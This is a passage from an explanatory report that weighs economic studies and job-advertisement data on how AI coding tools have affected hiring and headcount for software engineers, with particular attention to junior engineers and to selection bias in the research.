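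If readers have limited time, three times as many books would mean fewer ratings per book even if none of the books were worse. That probably explains part of the decline in ratings per book. The latest version of the paper has "Usage" in its title instead of "Quality", which was in the January title. But average star ratings also fell, and people read books containing AI-written text less than other books. Most of that gap is due to differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't. Authors who started publishing after the new tools arrived mostly produced low-quality work, while established authors released more books and still wrote much of the better material.

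Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated the gain in consumer surplus, the value that readers get beyond what they pay. In January they thought AI could eventually raise it by 25% to 50%. By May they had lowered the estimate to about 5%, or 10% if releases stayed at their peak. The number of books has tripled, but in the latest version of the paper they describe the gain to readers as modest.

Most of these authors publish their own work, so the study can't show what an employer would do with its staff. But new apps have followed a similar pattern, with many more releases and little or no growth in use. A software firm that adds features mainly because they have become easy to make could end up with more code to maintain and no extra revenue to pay engineers to do it.

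## Comparisons of firms: hiring and headcount after adopting AI tools

To find out whether AI changes staffing, researchers have to compare firms that use it with firms that don't, which is hard because firms choose when to adopt it. Raymond and Dillon, for example, compared large companies that eventually bought GitHub Copilot with companies that never did, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Relative to the other companies, the buyers' hiring of technical staff fell by 10.1%, but their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. The first result alone would suggest that AI was destroying jobs, and the second that it was creating them.

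The hiring boom of 2021 explains both figures. The firms that later bought Copilot had hired unusually fast that year, so their hiring had further to fall afterwards, but most of the people they hired were still there. Neither figure is therefore good evidence about Copilot's effects. Economists call this problem *selection*, meaning that the firms that adopt a technology already differ from other firms in ways that affect the result.

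### A natural experiment in buying software

Raymond and Dillon get around selection bias by using the timing of large companies' software contract reviews. An engineer at such a company can't install a new tool until legal, security and purchasing staff approve it, and those staff are easiest to bring together when an existing contract is due for review. All 5,414 firms in the study were paying GitHub to store and manage their code before it launched Copilot for companies in January 2023, and each had its next contract review scheduled by then. A firm with a review in February 2023 had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot months before a firm with a review in October.

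The method is a *staggered difference-in-differences*, which compares changes at firms that have had their review with changes at firms still waiting for theirs. This removes permanent differences between firms, such as size, from the comparison. The staffing data come from Revelio Labs, a company that builds employment histories mainly from LinkedIn profiles. The data end in June 2025, before coding agents had spread widely in large companies. On average the firms were 47 years old and had 8,284 employees, and together they employed 38% of American programmers.

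A year after the review, monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6% lower than at firms still waiting. Advertised technical jobs also fell by 14%, but they stayed open no longer than before, so the firms seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them.

The review might have affected hiring in some other way, for example if companies also set their budgets at that time of year. Raymond and Dillon tested this by looking at accountants, whose hiring did not fall after a review. They also looked at reviews before Copilot existed and found no effect on technical hiring. This second test is weaker evidence because it covers only the first two quarters after each review, while the fall in 2023 and 2024 appeared mostly in the third and fourth. The comparison with accountants can't rule out a budget cut that affected only engineers.

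### From 7.6% to 29%

The 7.6% fall in hiring is an average across all the firms that had a review. The review raised the share of firms with Copilot a year later by 19.3 percentage points. For most firms it made no difference, because they would have bought Copilot anyway or still hadn't bought it. If the review affected hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot, the entire fall came from about one firm in five, and hiring at those firms must have fallen about five times as much as the average.

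Raymond and Dillon do the division in logarithms, where a 7.6% fall is −0.079:

−0.079 ÷ 0.193 ≈ −0.41, or a fall of about 34%.

The 29% fall in the abstract comes from the same calculation with quarterly data. A firm that used to hire about 55 technical workers a quarter would hire about 39. The confidence interval is very wide, from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, because the calculation combines uncertainty about hiring with uncertainty about adoption. Even the 7.6% is only just distinguishable from zero. Hiring probably did fall, but the 29% is imprecise. It also applies only to firms that bought Copilot because of the review, and these firms may have reacted differently from enthusiasts that bought it at once.

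A year after a review, separations were 2.9% higher and technical headcount was 1.6% lower, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The data rule out a rise in separations of more than about 12%. The drop in headcount is about what the fall in hiring would produce. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of its technical staff.

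Although the study detected no change in headcount, its estimate does not rule out a large fall. Scaling the 1.6% in the same way as the hiring figure gives a fall of about 8% at the firms that the review induced to buy Copilot, with a range of roughly a 23% fall to a 10% rise. Raymond and Dillon describe the lost hires as less than 0.2% of a firm's total headcount per quarter. However, sixteen fewer hires a quarter is about 2% of its technical staff, and the losses would accumulate if they continued for several years.

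Copilot was also only one cause of the slump in technical hiring, which began in March 2022, ten months before Copilot launched. Quarterly technical hiring at these firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. This figure is separate from the Copilot estimate, which is also 29%. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of the decline to Copilot. The upper figure assumes that every buyer cut hiring as much as the firms that bought it because of their review.

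### Fewer junior engineers

Hiring fell mainly for junior workers in jobs that consist largely of writing code. Raymond and Dillon estimate that firms induced to adopt Copilot hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers. They detected no fall in hiring for experienced software engineers, or for systems and infrastructure engineers, who write less code.

This pattern is statistically stronger than the overall fall in hiring. The estimates for junior staff are negative in all four of the most coding-heavy roles and positive in all four of the least coding-heavy. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the coding-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that adoption reduced this to 52%. Among all hires into those roles, the junior share fell from 57% to 45%.

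The shift towards senior staff therefore came from hiring fewer juniors, with no sign that firms hired more seniors. The central estimate is that hiring of experienced software engineers fell by about 15%, though this is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms did become more selective about the experienced engineers they hired. Late in the first year after a review, these new hires had about 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree than before, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Firms also recruited 13% fewer experienced software engineers from outside, while the number of posts filled internally did not detectably change.

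Juniors lost out even though experiments often find that AI helps novices most. One reason may be that Copilot can make a junior much faster at small, well-defined coding tasks but can also let a senior colleague do those tasks without a junior. Raymond and Dillon think coding is easier to separate from the rest of a junior's job, whereas experienced engineers combine it with designing systems and working with other teams. They can't observe who did which task, so this is an interpretation, but it fits the pattern well.

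The difference between junior and senior hiring matters for the claim that rising output expectations keep headcount up. If cheaper code only led a firm to take on more software work, it would need proportionally more juniors and seniors. More work can't explain why firms hired fewer juniors but about as many seniors. If managers or customers did want more, that was not enough to maintain junior hiring. But managers may have cut hiring because they expected AI to save labour, before it had saved much. Raymond and Dillon can't distinguish the effect of such expectations from that of real productivity gains, and they think firms may start hiring juniors again if the early expectations were too high.

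A firm can also keep a junior post but change what it involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, studied a sample of 9.4 million American job advertisements from all industries. From the third quarter of 2023, the advertised tasks became less suitable for AI. About 52% of this decline came from employers advertising different jobs, and 39% from changes in the tasks listed for similar jobs. Junior posts changed in both ways, whereas senior posts changed mainly because employers advertised different jobs. The study does not compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, but it suggests that a junior engineer hired in 2025 may have been doing a different job from one hired in 2022.

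Microsoft owns GitHub, Dillon works for Microsoft's research division, and Raymond has received a Microsoft fellowship. The direction of any bias is hard to guess. A tool that lets firms hire fewer people without layoffs may appeal to buyers, but it is awkward publicity for a company whose customers include programmers.

### Coding agents and the review bottleneck

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides evidence on newer tools, following 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track engineering teams, and combine records of code with lists of assigned work, calendars and staff records.

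They also compare earlier adopters with later ones and with firms that haven't adopted, but they use adoption dates that the firms chose themselves. They argue that approval and testing take longer at some companies for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but it is a weaker safeguard than review dates set before the product existed, because a firm about to expand may also approve a new tool faster.

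| Change after a firm adopts | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

Only the rise in commits is statistically significant for assistants, while all three results are significant for agents. The gains are much smaller than those Demirer and colleagues found among individual developers, partly because the firm figures are averages that include engineers who rarely use the tools.

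Chen and Stratton measured finished work using Jira, a program teams use to list and assign tasks. They counted completed "issues" (pieces of work whose code has gone live) and completed "epics" (entire features or projects). Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted assistants or agents. For agents, the data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%, so most of the additional code did not become finished work.

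If issues had become larger, a flat count of issues would hide a real gain in output. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. This is evidence that managers did not respond to agents by assigning larger tasks. The model might not detect a change in quality, such as more careful testing of a feature with the same description.

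They attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. In their model, AI affects the quality of code as well as the speed of writing it, and lower quality makes the review bottleneck worse.

A hypothetical team submits 100 changes a week. Each review takes an hour, and a fifth of the changes need a second review, so reviewing takes 120 hours. With agents, the team submits 123 changes, 30% need a second review, and each review takes 10% longer. Reviewing everything now takes 176 hours, 47% more than before, though the number of changes rose only 23%. If the team still has 120 hours for reviewing, it can approve only 84 changes a week, fewer than before it had agents. A real team would probably find more time for reviewing or, like the company that He and colleagues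 studied, give much of the extra reviewing to AI.

Employment did not detectably change. For AI agents, Chen and Stratton can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, measured from LinkedIn data. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8% remains possible.

In a separate article, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton come closer to asking whether firms wanted more code. They used AI to sort about 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms by type of work. Before firms adopted coding assistants, 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks were ones AI could help with, mostly coding that needs little knowledge of the company. Adoption raised that share by one percentage point. They conclude that the tools "appear to amplify demand for coding output".

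An increase of one percentage point is weak evidence for that conclusion. If the number of other tasks stayed the same, engineers were doing only about 4% more of the tasks that AI helps with. The increase could also have come from engineers choosing quick tasks rather than from managers or customers asking for more. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that assistants would free engineers to spend much more time on strategy and planning.

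Jellyfish has a commercial interest in how people interpret these results. It checked the manuscript for confidential information but, according to Chen and Stratton, did not review its scientific content. In a post about an earlier version, Jellyfish noted that firms had not shipped significantly more features and suggested that the time saved might be going into extra testing, more thorough reviews or more complex work. This is close to the claim that rising standards use up the time saved, but the post offers little evidence for it beyond an 18% increase in the amount of code in AI-assisted pull requests. Jellyfish also advises managers to measure where work is delayed, which its product helps them do.

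### Small firms that spend heavily on AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reports the most optimistic result. It links AI spending to employment at 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. The spending data come from Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for businesses, and the staffing data come from Revelio Labs. Kharazian and Stevens work at Ramp, and Simon works at Revelio Labs.

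In the study, a firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. The third of adopters that spent the most per employee in those months, the heavy adopters, averaged $33.67 per employee per month. The other two-thirds, the light adopters, averaged $2.78. Over the two years after adoption, average headcount was 10.2% higher at heavy adopters than at comparable firms that had not yet adopted. At light adopters it was 0.6% lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

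Heavy adopters had 12% more entry-level staff and 7.3% more engineers. They also had more people in sales, administration and customer service, so growth extended beyond the work that AI makes cheaper. The gain was clearest in the information sector, which includes many software firms, where heavy adopters' headcount rose by 13.4%. The margin of error puts that increase between about 1% and 27%.

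The adopters were already growing faster than other firms before they bought AI. In the year before adoption, median headcount growth was 8.9% at heavy adopters and 5.4% at light ones. At firms that never adopted, it was 1.6% in the year to December 2024. About a third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money is likely to hire people and buy AI tools in the same few months. Its headcount would have grown without the tools, so a simple comparison of adopters with other firms would overstate AI's effect on headcount.

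To address this problem, Kharazian and colleagues compare each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later. Before adoption, adopters as a whole had grown at a similar rate to their comparison firms. Heavy adopters were less well matched, and their headcount differed from the comparison firms' by a statistically significant amount in 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months tested. Chance alone would produce such a difference in about one month in twenty, but headcounts in neighbouring months are closely related, so the three months may indicate bias but do not prove it. The result for the information sector is more convincing because it has no such months.

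But even firms that matched perfectly before adoption might not have kept growing at the same rate without AI. A company might buy AI when it wins a large customer or raises money, and the later adopter it is compared with may not have reached that point yet. The size of the effect makes this explanation more likely. The average heavy adopter had 27 employees, so 10.2% more staff is almost three people. At the group's average salary, they would cost about $340,000 a year, while the firm was initially spending about $11,000 a year on AI. By 18 months after adoption, the estimated gain in headcount had reached 32%. It seems more likely that much of the money for new staff came from growth the firms would have had anyway than that AI made them so much more successful.

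The definition of a heavy adopter could also exaggerate the effect. It divides early AI spending by the number of staff just before adoption. If a firm with 20 employees is about to hire five more and buys subscriptions for all 25, its spending per existing employee looks 25% higher, so planned hiring would help put it in the heavy group. This probably accounts for only a small part of the result, since headcount was only 2% higher after three months.

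Kharazian and colleagues advise young people choosing between similar firms to pick the one that uses AI. That may be sensible, since a growing firm can offer better prospects whatever caused its growth. But the data don't show that a firm will grow if it spends more on AI. Ramp and Revelio Labs sell services to businesses, and a finding that AI-heavy firms are hiring is useful publicity for both. They did publish the unfavourable checks, which makes the result easier to judge.

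### Earlier AI and other comparisons

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied an older generation of AI, using data from 2010 to 2023. They used résumés to find out what each firm's AI specialists were building, and estimated which other employees' tasks those systems could do. Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms anyway, so the study relied on the fact that firms tend to keep recruiting from the same universities. If those universities start producing more AI graduates, the firm can adopt AI more cheaply for reasons unrelated to its own growth.

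Firms that adopted AI grew faster in revenue, profits and employment, but jobs whose tasks AI could do made up a smaller share of their staff. A large increase (one standard deviation) in an occupation's average exposure to AI reduced its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. The loss was smaller when AI affected only a few of the occupation's tasks, because workers could spend more time on the others. Taking both effects together, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 3% relative to the least exposed within the same firm, but faster growth at adopting firms slightly more than made up for this. Engineering occupations were among the exceptions, losing nearly 2% of their share of total employment over five years.

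This resembles the claim that rising output expectations keep headcount up, since a firm can grow enough to offset the labour it saves. But Hampole and colleagues measured the growth of entire firms, which doesn't show that customers had come to expect more. Most of their data also predate tools that can write a program from a description.

Selection had the opposite effect in this study. The estimates that correct for it are about 30% larger than the simple ones, because the adopters tended to be large, profitable companies, which normally grow more slowly than small ones. Selection can therefore bias simple comparisons in either direction. They probably make AI look better for jobs than it is among Ramp's customers, but they made it look worse in this older sample.

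A 2025 paper by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, cited by Raymond and Dillon, uses American résumés and job advertisements and describes generative AI as "seniority-biased technological change", which is consistent with the shift away from junior hires. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, now titled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025), found no measurable effect on hours or earnings. Their earlier work, according to Hampole and colleagues, found that younger and higher-achieving workers were more likely to use AI, so selection can also distort comparisons between individuals.

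### Why the results differ

| Study | AI tools and end of data | Firms | Change in headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Copilot, June 2025 | Average of 8,284 staff | Technical staff −1.6%, not significant |
| Chen and Stratton | Assistants and agents, March 2026 | Jellyfish's customers | No detectable change |
| Kharazian and colleagues, heavy adopters | Any paid AI, February 2026 | Average of 27 staff | +10.2% |
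| Kharazian and colleagues, light adopters | Any paid AI, February 2026 | Average of 193 staff | −0.6%, not significant |

The first two results are compatible, because a fall in hiring like the one after Copilot reviews would reduce the number of engineers by a few percent in its first year, which Chen and Stratton could not have detected. Their data may also end too early to show the full effect of agents. Anthropic first offered a business version of Claude Code in August 2025, seven months before the data end. Technical hiring took about five months to start falling after Copilot reviews, and headcount responds more slowly than hiring.

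The 40% fall in junior engineering hires is harder to reconcile with the 12% rise in entry-level staff at heavy adopters. Firm size probably explains much of the difference. A start-up with 27 employees may have dozens of product ideas it can't afford to develop, whereas an established multinational already has a large product and a large staff to maintain it. Raymond and Dillon suggest that smaller and younger firms may respond to cheaper software by expanding more.

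The light adopters in Ramp's data support this explanation. They are much larger firms than the heavy adopters, and their total headcount barely changed after they adopted AI. However, the entry-level share of their staff fell by about half a percentage point, while the share of managers and other senior staff rose by slightly more. Firms that bought Copilot also shifted towards senior staff. At heavy adopters in Ramp's data, both shares moved in the opposite direction.

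The small firms' growth also affects total employment less than the percentages suggest. The 1,664 heavy adopters had about 44,000 employees between them, and the 3,969 light adopters had about 768,000. If the average effects applied equally to every employee, a 10.2% rise at the heavy adopters would add about 4,500 jobs, and a 0.6% fall at the light adopters would remove about 4,600. A fall too small to detect at larger firms could therefore outweigh a large rise at small ones, although the 0.6% fall could easily be due to chance, so these figures don't show that the two effects cancelled out. Some of the small firms' growth may also have come from taking business from competitors, which these comparisons would count as a gain.

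### Steady headcount and higher expectations

None of these studies measures what customers or managers expected. Steady headcount is evidence that they expected more output only if engineers' productivity rose enough that headcount would otherwise have fallen noticeably.

At the firms that adopted agents, any fall in the number of engineers would probably have been too small for Chen and Stratton to detect, even if output expectations hadn't risen. If the 23% rise in pull requests means that engineers wrote code 23% faster, and coding takes 30% of their time, then by Amdahl's law the whole job becomes about 6% faster. A firm that wanted no more software than before would need about 6% fewer engineers, or about 11% fewer if coding took 61% of their time, the highest published estimate. Chen and Stratton can rule out only falls of more than 13.8%, so their result for engineers is compatible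 both with expectations rising enough to absorb the entire gain and with expectations not rising at all.

Their more precise result for total staff doesn't rule out a 6% cut in engineers. If engineers are 30% of a firm's employees, that cut would reduce total headcount by less than 2%, and a fall of up to 2.9% is consistent with the data. Extra reviewing would make the saving in labour smaller. A firm can keep all its engineers because AI has saved them little time overall, while its managers may believe that productivity has jumped because they see many more pull requests.

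The output figures are a better test, because firms would have produced more or better software if rising expectations had absorbed the gain. Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in completed tasks or features, and no sign that tasks had become larger. Output could still have risen by several percent, and customers may have received better software that the task counts missed. But so far the data don't favor higher expectations over the simpler explanation that much of the gain was lost at review.

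Firms that bought Copilot are harder to fit into the optimistic account, because their hiring probably fell. Some may have raised their output expectations considerably and still needed fewer new engineers. Others may have kept the same expectations and let headcount shrink slowly as people resigned. In the first year, either kind of firm could report that it had adopted AI, dismissed nobody and kept nearly all its engineers.

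## Employment statistics and job advertisements for software workers

Erik Brynjolfsson objected in June 2026 that some of the headcount growth among Ramp's heavy AI spenders may have come from taking business from competitors (Herrera, 2026, *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up*). National statistics largely avoid this problem because they count jobs lost at competitors as well as jobs gained at adopters and new firms. But they don't record which firms use AI, so researchers have to compare occupations and dates instead. The most important date, ChatGPT's release in November 2022, fell in the middle of a downturn in the technology industry.

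### Coder employment since ChatGPT

Crane and Soto measured employment with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the American unemployment rate. They identified coders using a Labor Department database that rates how important programming is to each occupation, from 1 to 5. They set the threshold at 2.76, just high enough to leave out IT managers. The group makes up about 3.7% of American employment, or 5.8 million people. Most are software developers, computer scientists and web developers, but it also includes astronomers.

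The database has no programming score for software developers, and an estimate from their listed tasks came to only 2.28, because the list is mostly about planning and meeting clients. Crane and Soto included developers anyway, after finding that those who described their own duties in another survey often mentioned writing code.

| Yearly growth in coder jobs | Before ChatGPT | Since |
|---|---|---|
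| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Industries where over 10% of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% |

Few of these people work for companies that sell software products. Crane and Soto say about 40% are in computer systems design, which is mostly contract software and IT services, although their breakdown for 2022 shows 33%. Software publishers employ about 1%. A national figure for coders therefore covers far more contractors and in-house programmers than engineers at firms like Box.

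Coders might have done badly only because they work in industries that slumped. To allow for this, Crane and Soto built a comparison series, which estimates how coder employment would have changed if it had moved in line with other jobs in the same industries. Take 100 coders, 60 in IT services and 40 in banking. Over a year, other jobs in IT services fall by 5% and other jobs in banking rise by 10%. The comparison series changes by

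0.6 × (−5%) + 0.4 × 10% = +1%.

If the number of coders falls by 2%, that is 3 percentage points below the expected change, and Crane and Soto attribute the gap to something that affected coders but not their colleagues. They repeat the calculation every month and chain the results together.

Researchers found that, relative to a comparison series meant to account for the industry slump, coder employment grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT's release than before. If that series is right, the slump explains only a small part of the slowdown.

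The published results imply that the series grew by about 5% a year after ChatGPT, which is implausibly fast. The government's much larger survey of employers shows private employment growing by 0.8% a year and jobs in coder-heavy industries shrinking by 1%. The series probably drifts upwards because it chains together monthly household figures, which are noisy for small industries. A steady drift would cancel out when comparing the years before and after ChatGPT, and Crane and Soto's test on the occupations least exposed to AI suggests that it mostly does. Workers in those occupations also kept falling behind their comparison series, by almost 4% a year, but in the main version of the test they fell behind no faster after ChatGPT.

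The results depend more on how coders are defined. When Crane and Soto made the group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, roughly half of the estimates lost statistical significance, though nearly all still pointed to slower growth.

Even if the 3 points are accurate, they don't rule out a Jevons effect. If cheaper code made software companies expand, they would also employ more staff in other jobs, which would raise the comparison series and make coder employment look weaker. For example, Crane and Soto's method finds a large negative shock to bank tellers after 1980 because their number stayed flat while the rest of banking grew, but cash machines had helped banking grow. The method can detect that an industry is using a smaller proportion of some kind of worker, but not whether the same technology also enlarged the industry.

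A shortfall of 3% a year on 5.8 million jobs comes to about 500,000 after three years. Crane and Soto warn against reading this as the number of jobs AI has eliminated. Many of the people who would have held these coding jobs will have found work in other occupations, some of which may now involve more coding. The figure also excludes any jobs that AI created elsewhere. Firms may also have hired less because they expected AI to save labour later.

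### The downturn of 2022

Several things went wrong for technology companies in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March. Advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta as people spent less time online after the pandemic. The cryptocurrency boom collapsed, and the tax treatment of research spending changed.

| Yearly employment growth | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | Since ChatGPT |
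|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Computer systems design | 3.3% | 3.9% | −1.3% |
| Software publishers | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% |

These figures come from the employer survey and cover everyone in the industry, including sales and support staff. Total headcount at software publishers has barely changed since ChatGPT's release, whereas it used to grow by almost 9% a year. The steady headcount looks like the hiring paradox, but growth stopped either because these companies wanted far fewer new people than before or because they still had extra staff from hiring during the pandemic.

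Crane and Soto found support for the second explanation. Industries that grew fast before the pandemic generally grew somewhat more slowly afterwards, and by mid-2025 employment in coder-heavy industries was almost exactly at the level expected from that pattern. Although the growth rate alone suggests serious damage to employment, the level of employment suggests a return to trend after over-hiring. If growth stays near zero for several more years, over-hiring will no longer be a good explanation.

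The timing is ambiguous. Coder employment fell well behind the comparison series only from mid-2024, which AI explains better than the events of 2022 do. But a statistical test dates the change in trend to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test conflates the end of the pandemic with the arrival of AI, and they acknowledge that their samples are too small to settle the question. By Raymond and Dillon's estimates, causes other than Copilot account for between half and nine-tenths of the fall in technical hiring.

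The tax change complicates the comparison because it applied to coders in particular. Until 2022, an American company could deduct research spending, generally including developers' salaries, from its taxable income at once. It then had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, which made developers more expensive in the short run. Crane and Soto's comparison series can't remove this effect, since the change didn't apply to the salaries of a software firm's accountants or salespeople. The two studies they cite disagree on whether firms cut research spending as a result. Crane and Soto's best counterargument is that coders also fell behind, by about 3 points a year, in industries that employ few of them and do less software research.

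### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP data to follow firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with and divided them into five groups. The most exposed group includes software developers and customer service staff.

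They found no widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were about 89 in 2026. That is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did in the other groups. Older workers had no comparable shortfall. Most of the shortfall among young workers came from reduced hiring, and little came from separations.

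By the simpler measure the paper now uses, the shortfall grew by 4 percentage points in about a year, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The paper's first version, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline and a revision reported 16%, but those figures are not directly comparable because they came from a method that removed changes affecting everyone at the same firm.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *The Trouble with Timing*, objected that the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. Almost half of it had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised around it. They blame interest rates, which the Federal Reserve raised by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet work on the economics team at Google,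 which has an interest in AI not being blamed.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) partly concede the point about timing in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. With controls for firm-wide changes, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that something other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. The 19% figure includes that earlier fall, so AI probably doesn't account for all of it. In the August revision, estimates with these controls had also become more sensitive to how the researchers set them up.

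They have a better answer on interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others, because high rates hurt construction workers most. The shortfall also kept growing long after rates had peaked. This only partly answers the objection, since their measure of sensitivity is coarse and covers workers of all ages. The St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) points out that young people usually suffer first when hiring slows. But a general slowdown doesn't easily explain why young workers in less exposed jobs did so much better.

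Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the over-hiring explanation by noting that exposed occupations had already returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs by November 2022, and later fell below it. The pattern also remained when they repeated the analysis without technology firms and without computer occupations. This counts against both over-hiring by technology firms and the research tax as explanations for the pattern among young workers in general. It can't show whether they explain the fall among software developers, because the analysis without computer occupations excludes them. The paper says the steep fall among young developers "is a consequence of various factors".

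The evidence has two other weaknesses. The shortfall shrinks after adjusting for education, which could mean either that something other than AI hurt graduates or that AI hurt them because it can do what they learned at university. The shortfall is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the ADP figures monthly, shows a large fall in software developers' employment at ages 22 to 25, modest falls in the next-youngest groups and growth at older ages. If customers' rising expectations are creating more software work, experienced engineers are getting the jobs.

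### Job advertisements

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, publishes an index of online job advertisements. According to its report *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025), advertisements for technology jobs of all kinds more than doubled between February 2020 and early 2022, but by July 2025 they were 36% below their February 2020 level.

Job advertisements for software developers have since recovered a little. In July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab reported that they had risen by almost 15% since late February 2025, while advertisements for all jobs had fallen by 7%. The total for all jobs was back at its pre-pandemic level, but developer advertisements were still 27.5% below theirs. In Britain, similarly, developer advertisements rose 14% from January 2025 to summer 2026, while those for all jobs fell about 10%, according to Fortune (2026).

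Indeed measured the rise in American developer advertisements from the launch of Claude Code on 24 February 2025 and called the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored". The size of the rise depends heavily on the starting date. Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026) put developer advertisements 31.8% below their pre-pandemic level on 23 January 2026, up less than 1% in a year. Measured from January 2025, the rise to July 2026 is only about 7%. Late February seems to have been a low point, and it is hard to see how Claude Code could have changed hiring plans as soon as it launched.

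Indeed also found that job advertisements recovered most strongly between May 2025 and May 2026 in occupations exposed to AI. Advertisements for these occupations had fallen the most since 2022, so the recovery may be an ordinary rebound.

Senior posts accounted for 71% of the increase in developer advertisements over that year, and posts below senior level for the other 29%. Posts with "AI" in the title, some of which were also senior, accounted for 37% of the increase. The figure for AI titles is harder to interpret, because an employer can add "AI" to the title of a job it would have advertised anyway.

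Data more recent than Indeed's July figures suggest that the recovery has stalled. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), published in November, uses data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. It reports that engineering openings grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% over the past year, and that there are now fewer than in March. A general shortage of vacancies is unlikely to be the reason, because the American economy as a whole had 7.7 million openings in October, the most in over two years (*Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years*, Indianapolis Business Journal, 2026).

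Openings for product managers, who decide what engineers should build, are at their highest in nearly four years, as we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the "decide" stage. However, Rachitsky finds that actual hiring of product managers has been flat or falling.

### Why advertisements and employment can diverge

Job advertisements can rise quickly from a low level while employment barely grows, because most of the new hires replace people who leave. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 100 of them leave every year, and each advertisement leads to one hire. In a boom, employers advertise 150 posts and employment grows by 5%. In a slump, they advertise 90 and employment falls by about 1%. The next year they advertise 15% more posts, or about 104, but employment grows by only 0.4%.

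The figures also cover different periods. The slowdown that Crane and Soto report is an average over the whole period since November 2022, whereas the rise in advertisements began in 2025. That rise could be an early sign of faster employment growth.

Advertisements don't always lead to hires. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen by 44% in TrueUp's data, while American companies' hiring of software engineers has fallen by 17%, according to Rachitsky. In the year to April 2026, these companies hired about 113,000, less than half the 239,000 at the 2022 peak. The openings and hiring figures come from different sources, and only the hiring figures are limited to the United States, so growth in openings elsewhere could explain some of the contrast.

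Rachitsky's explanation is that good engineers have become harder to recruit. If so, employers should be raising pay to attract them. But in Indeed's January update, developers' wages were growing by 2.1% a year, the same as in the labour market as a whole, and Crane and Soto found no change in the trend of coders' wages around 2022. A shortage might still exist among the most sought-after specialists. Some of the rise in advertisements may instead have come from generative AI making them easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that the technology leads employers to post more jobs they are less intent on filling.

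Shares of hiring can mislead in a similar way. *Are Software Engineers Being Replaced by AI?* (Neti, 2026) uses data from the pay-software company Pave on more than 8,600 firms. Software engineers rose from 19.3% of new hires in late 2023 to 22.8% in the third quarter of 2025, and Neti suggests the Jevons paradox as an explanation. But Neti doesn't report total hiring, and if it fell by more than about 15%, these firms hired fewer engineers than before. The Pave data are consistent with Indeed's on seniority, since the share of engineers in the two most junior grades fell from 19.2% to 13.9%.

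### Which workers the statistics miss

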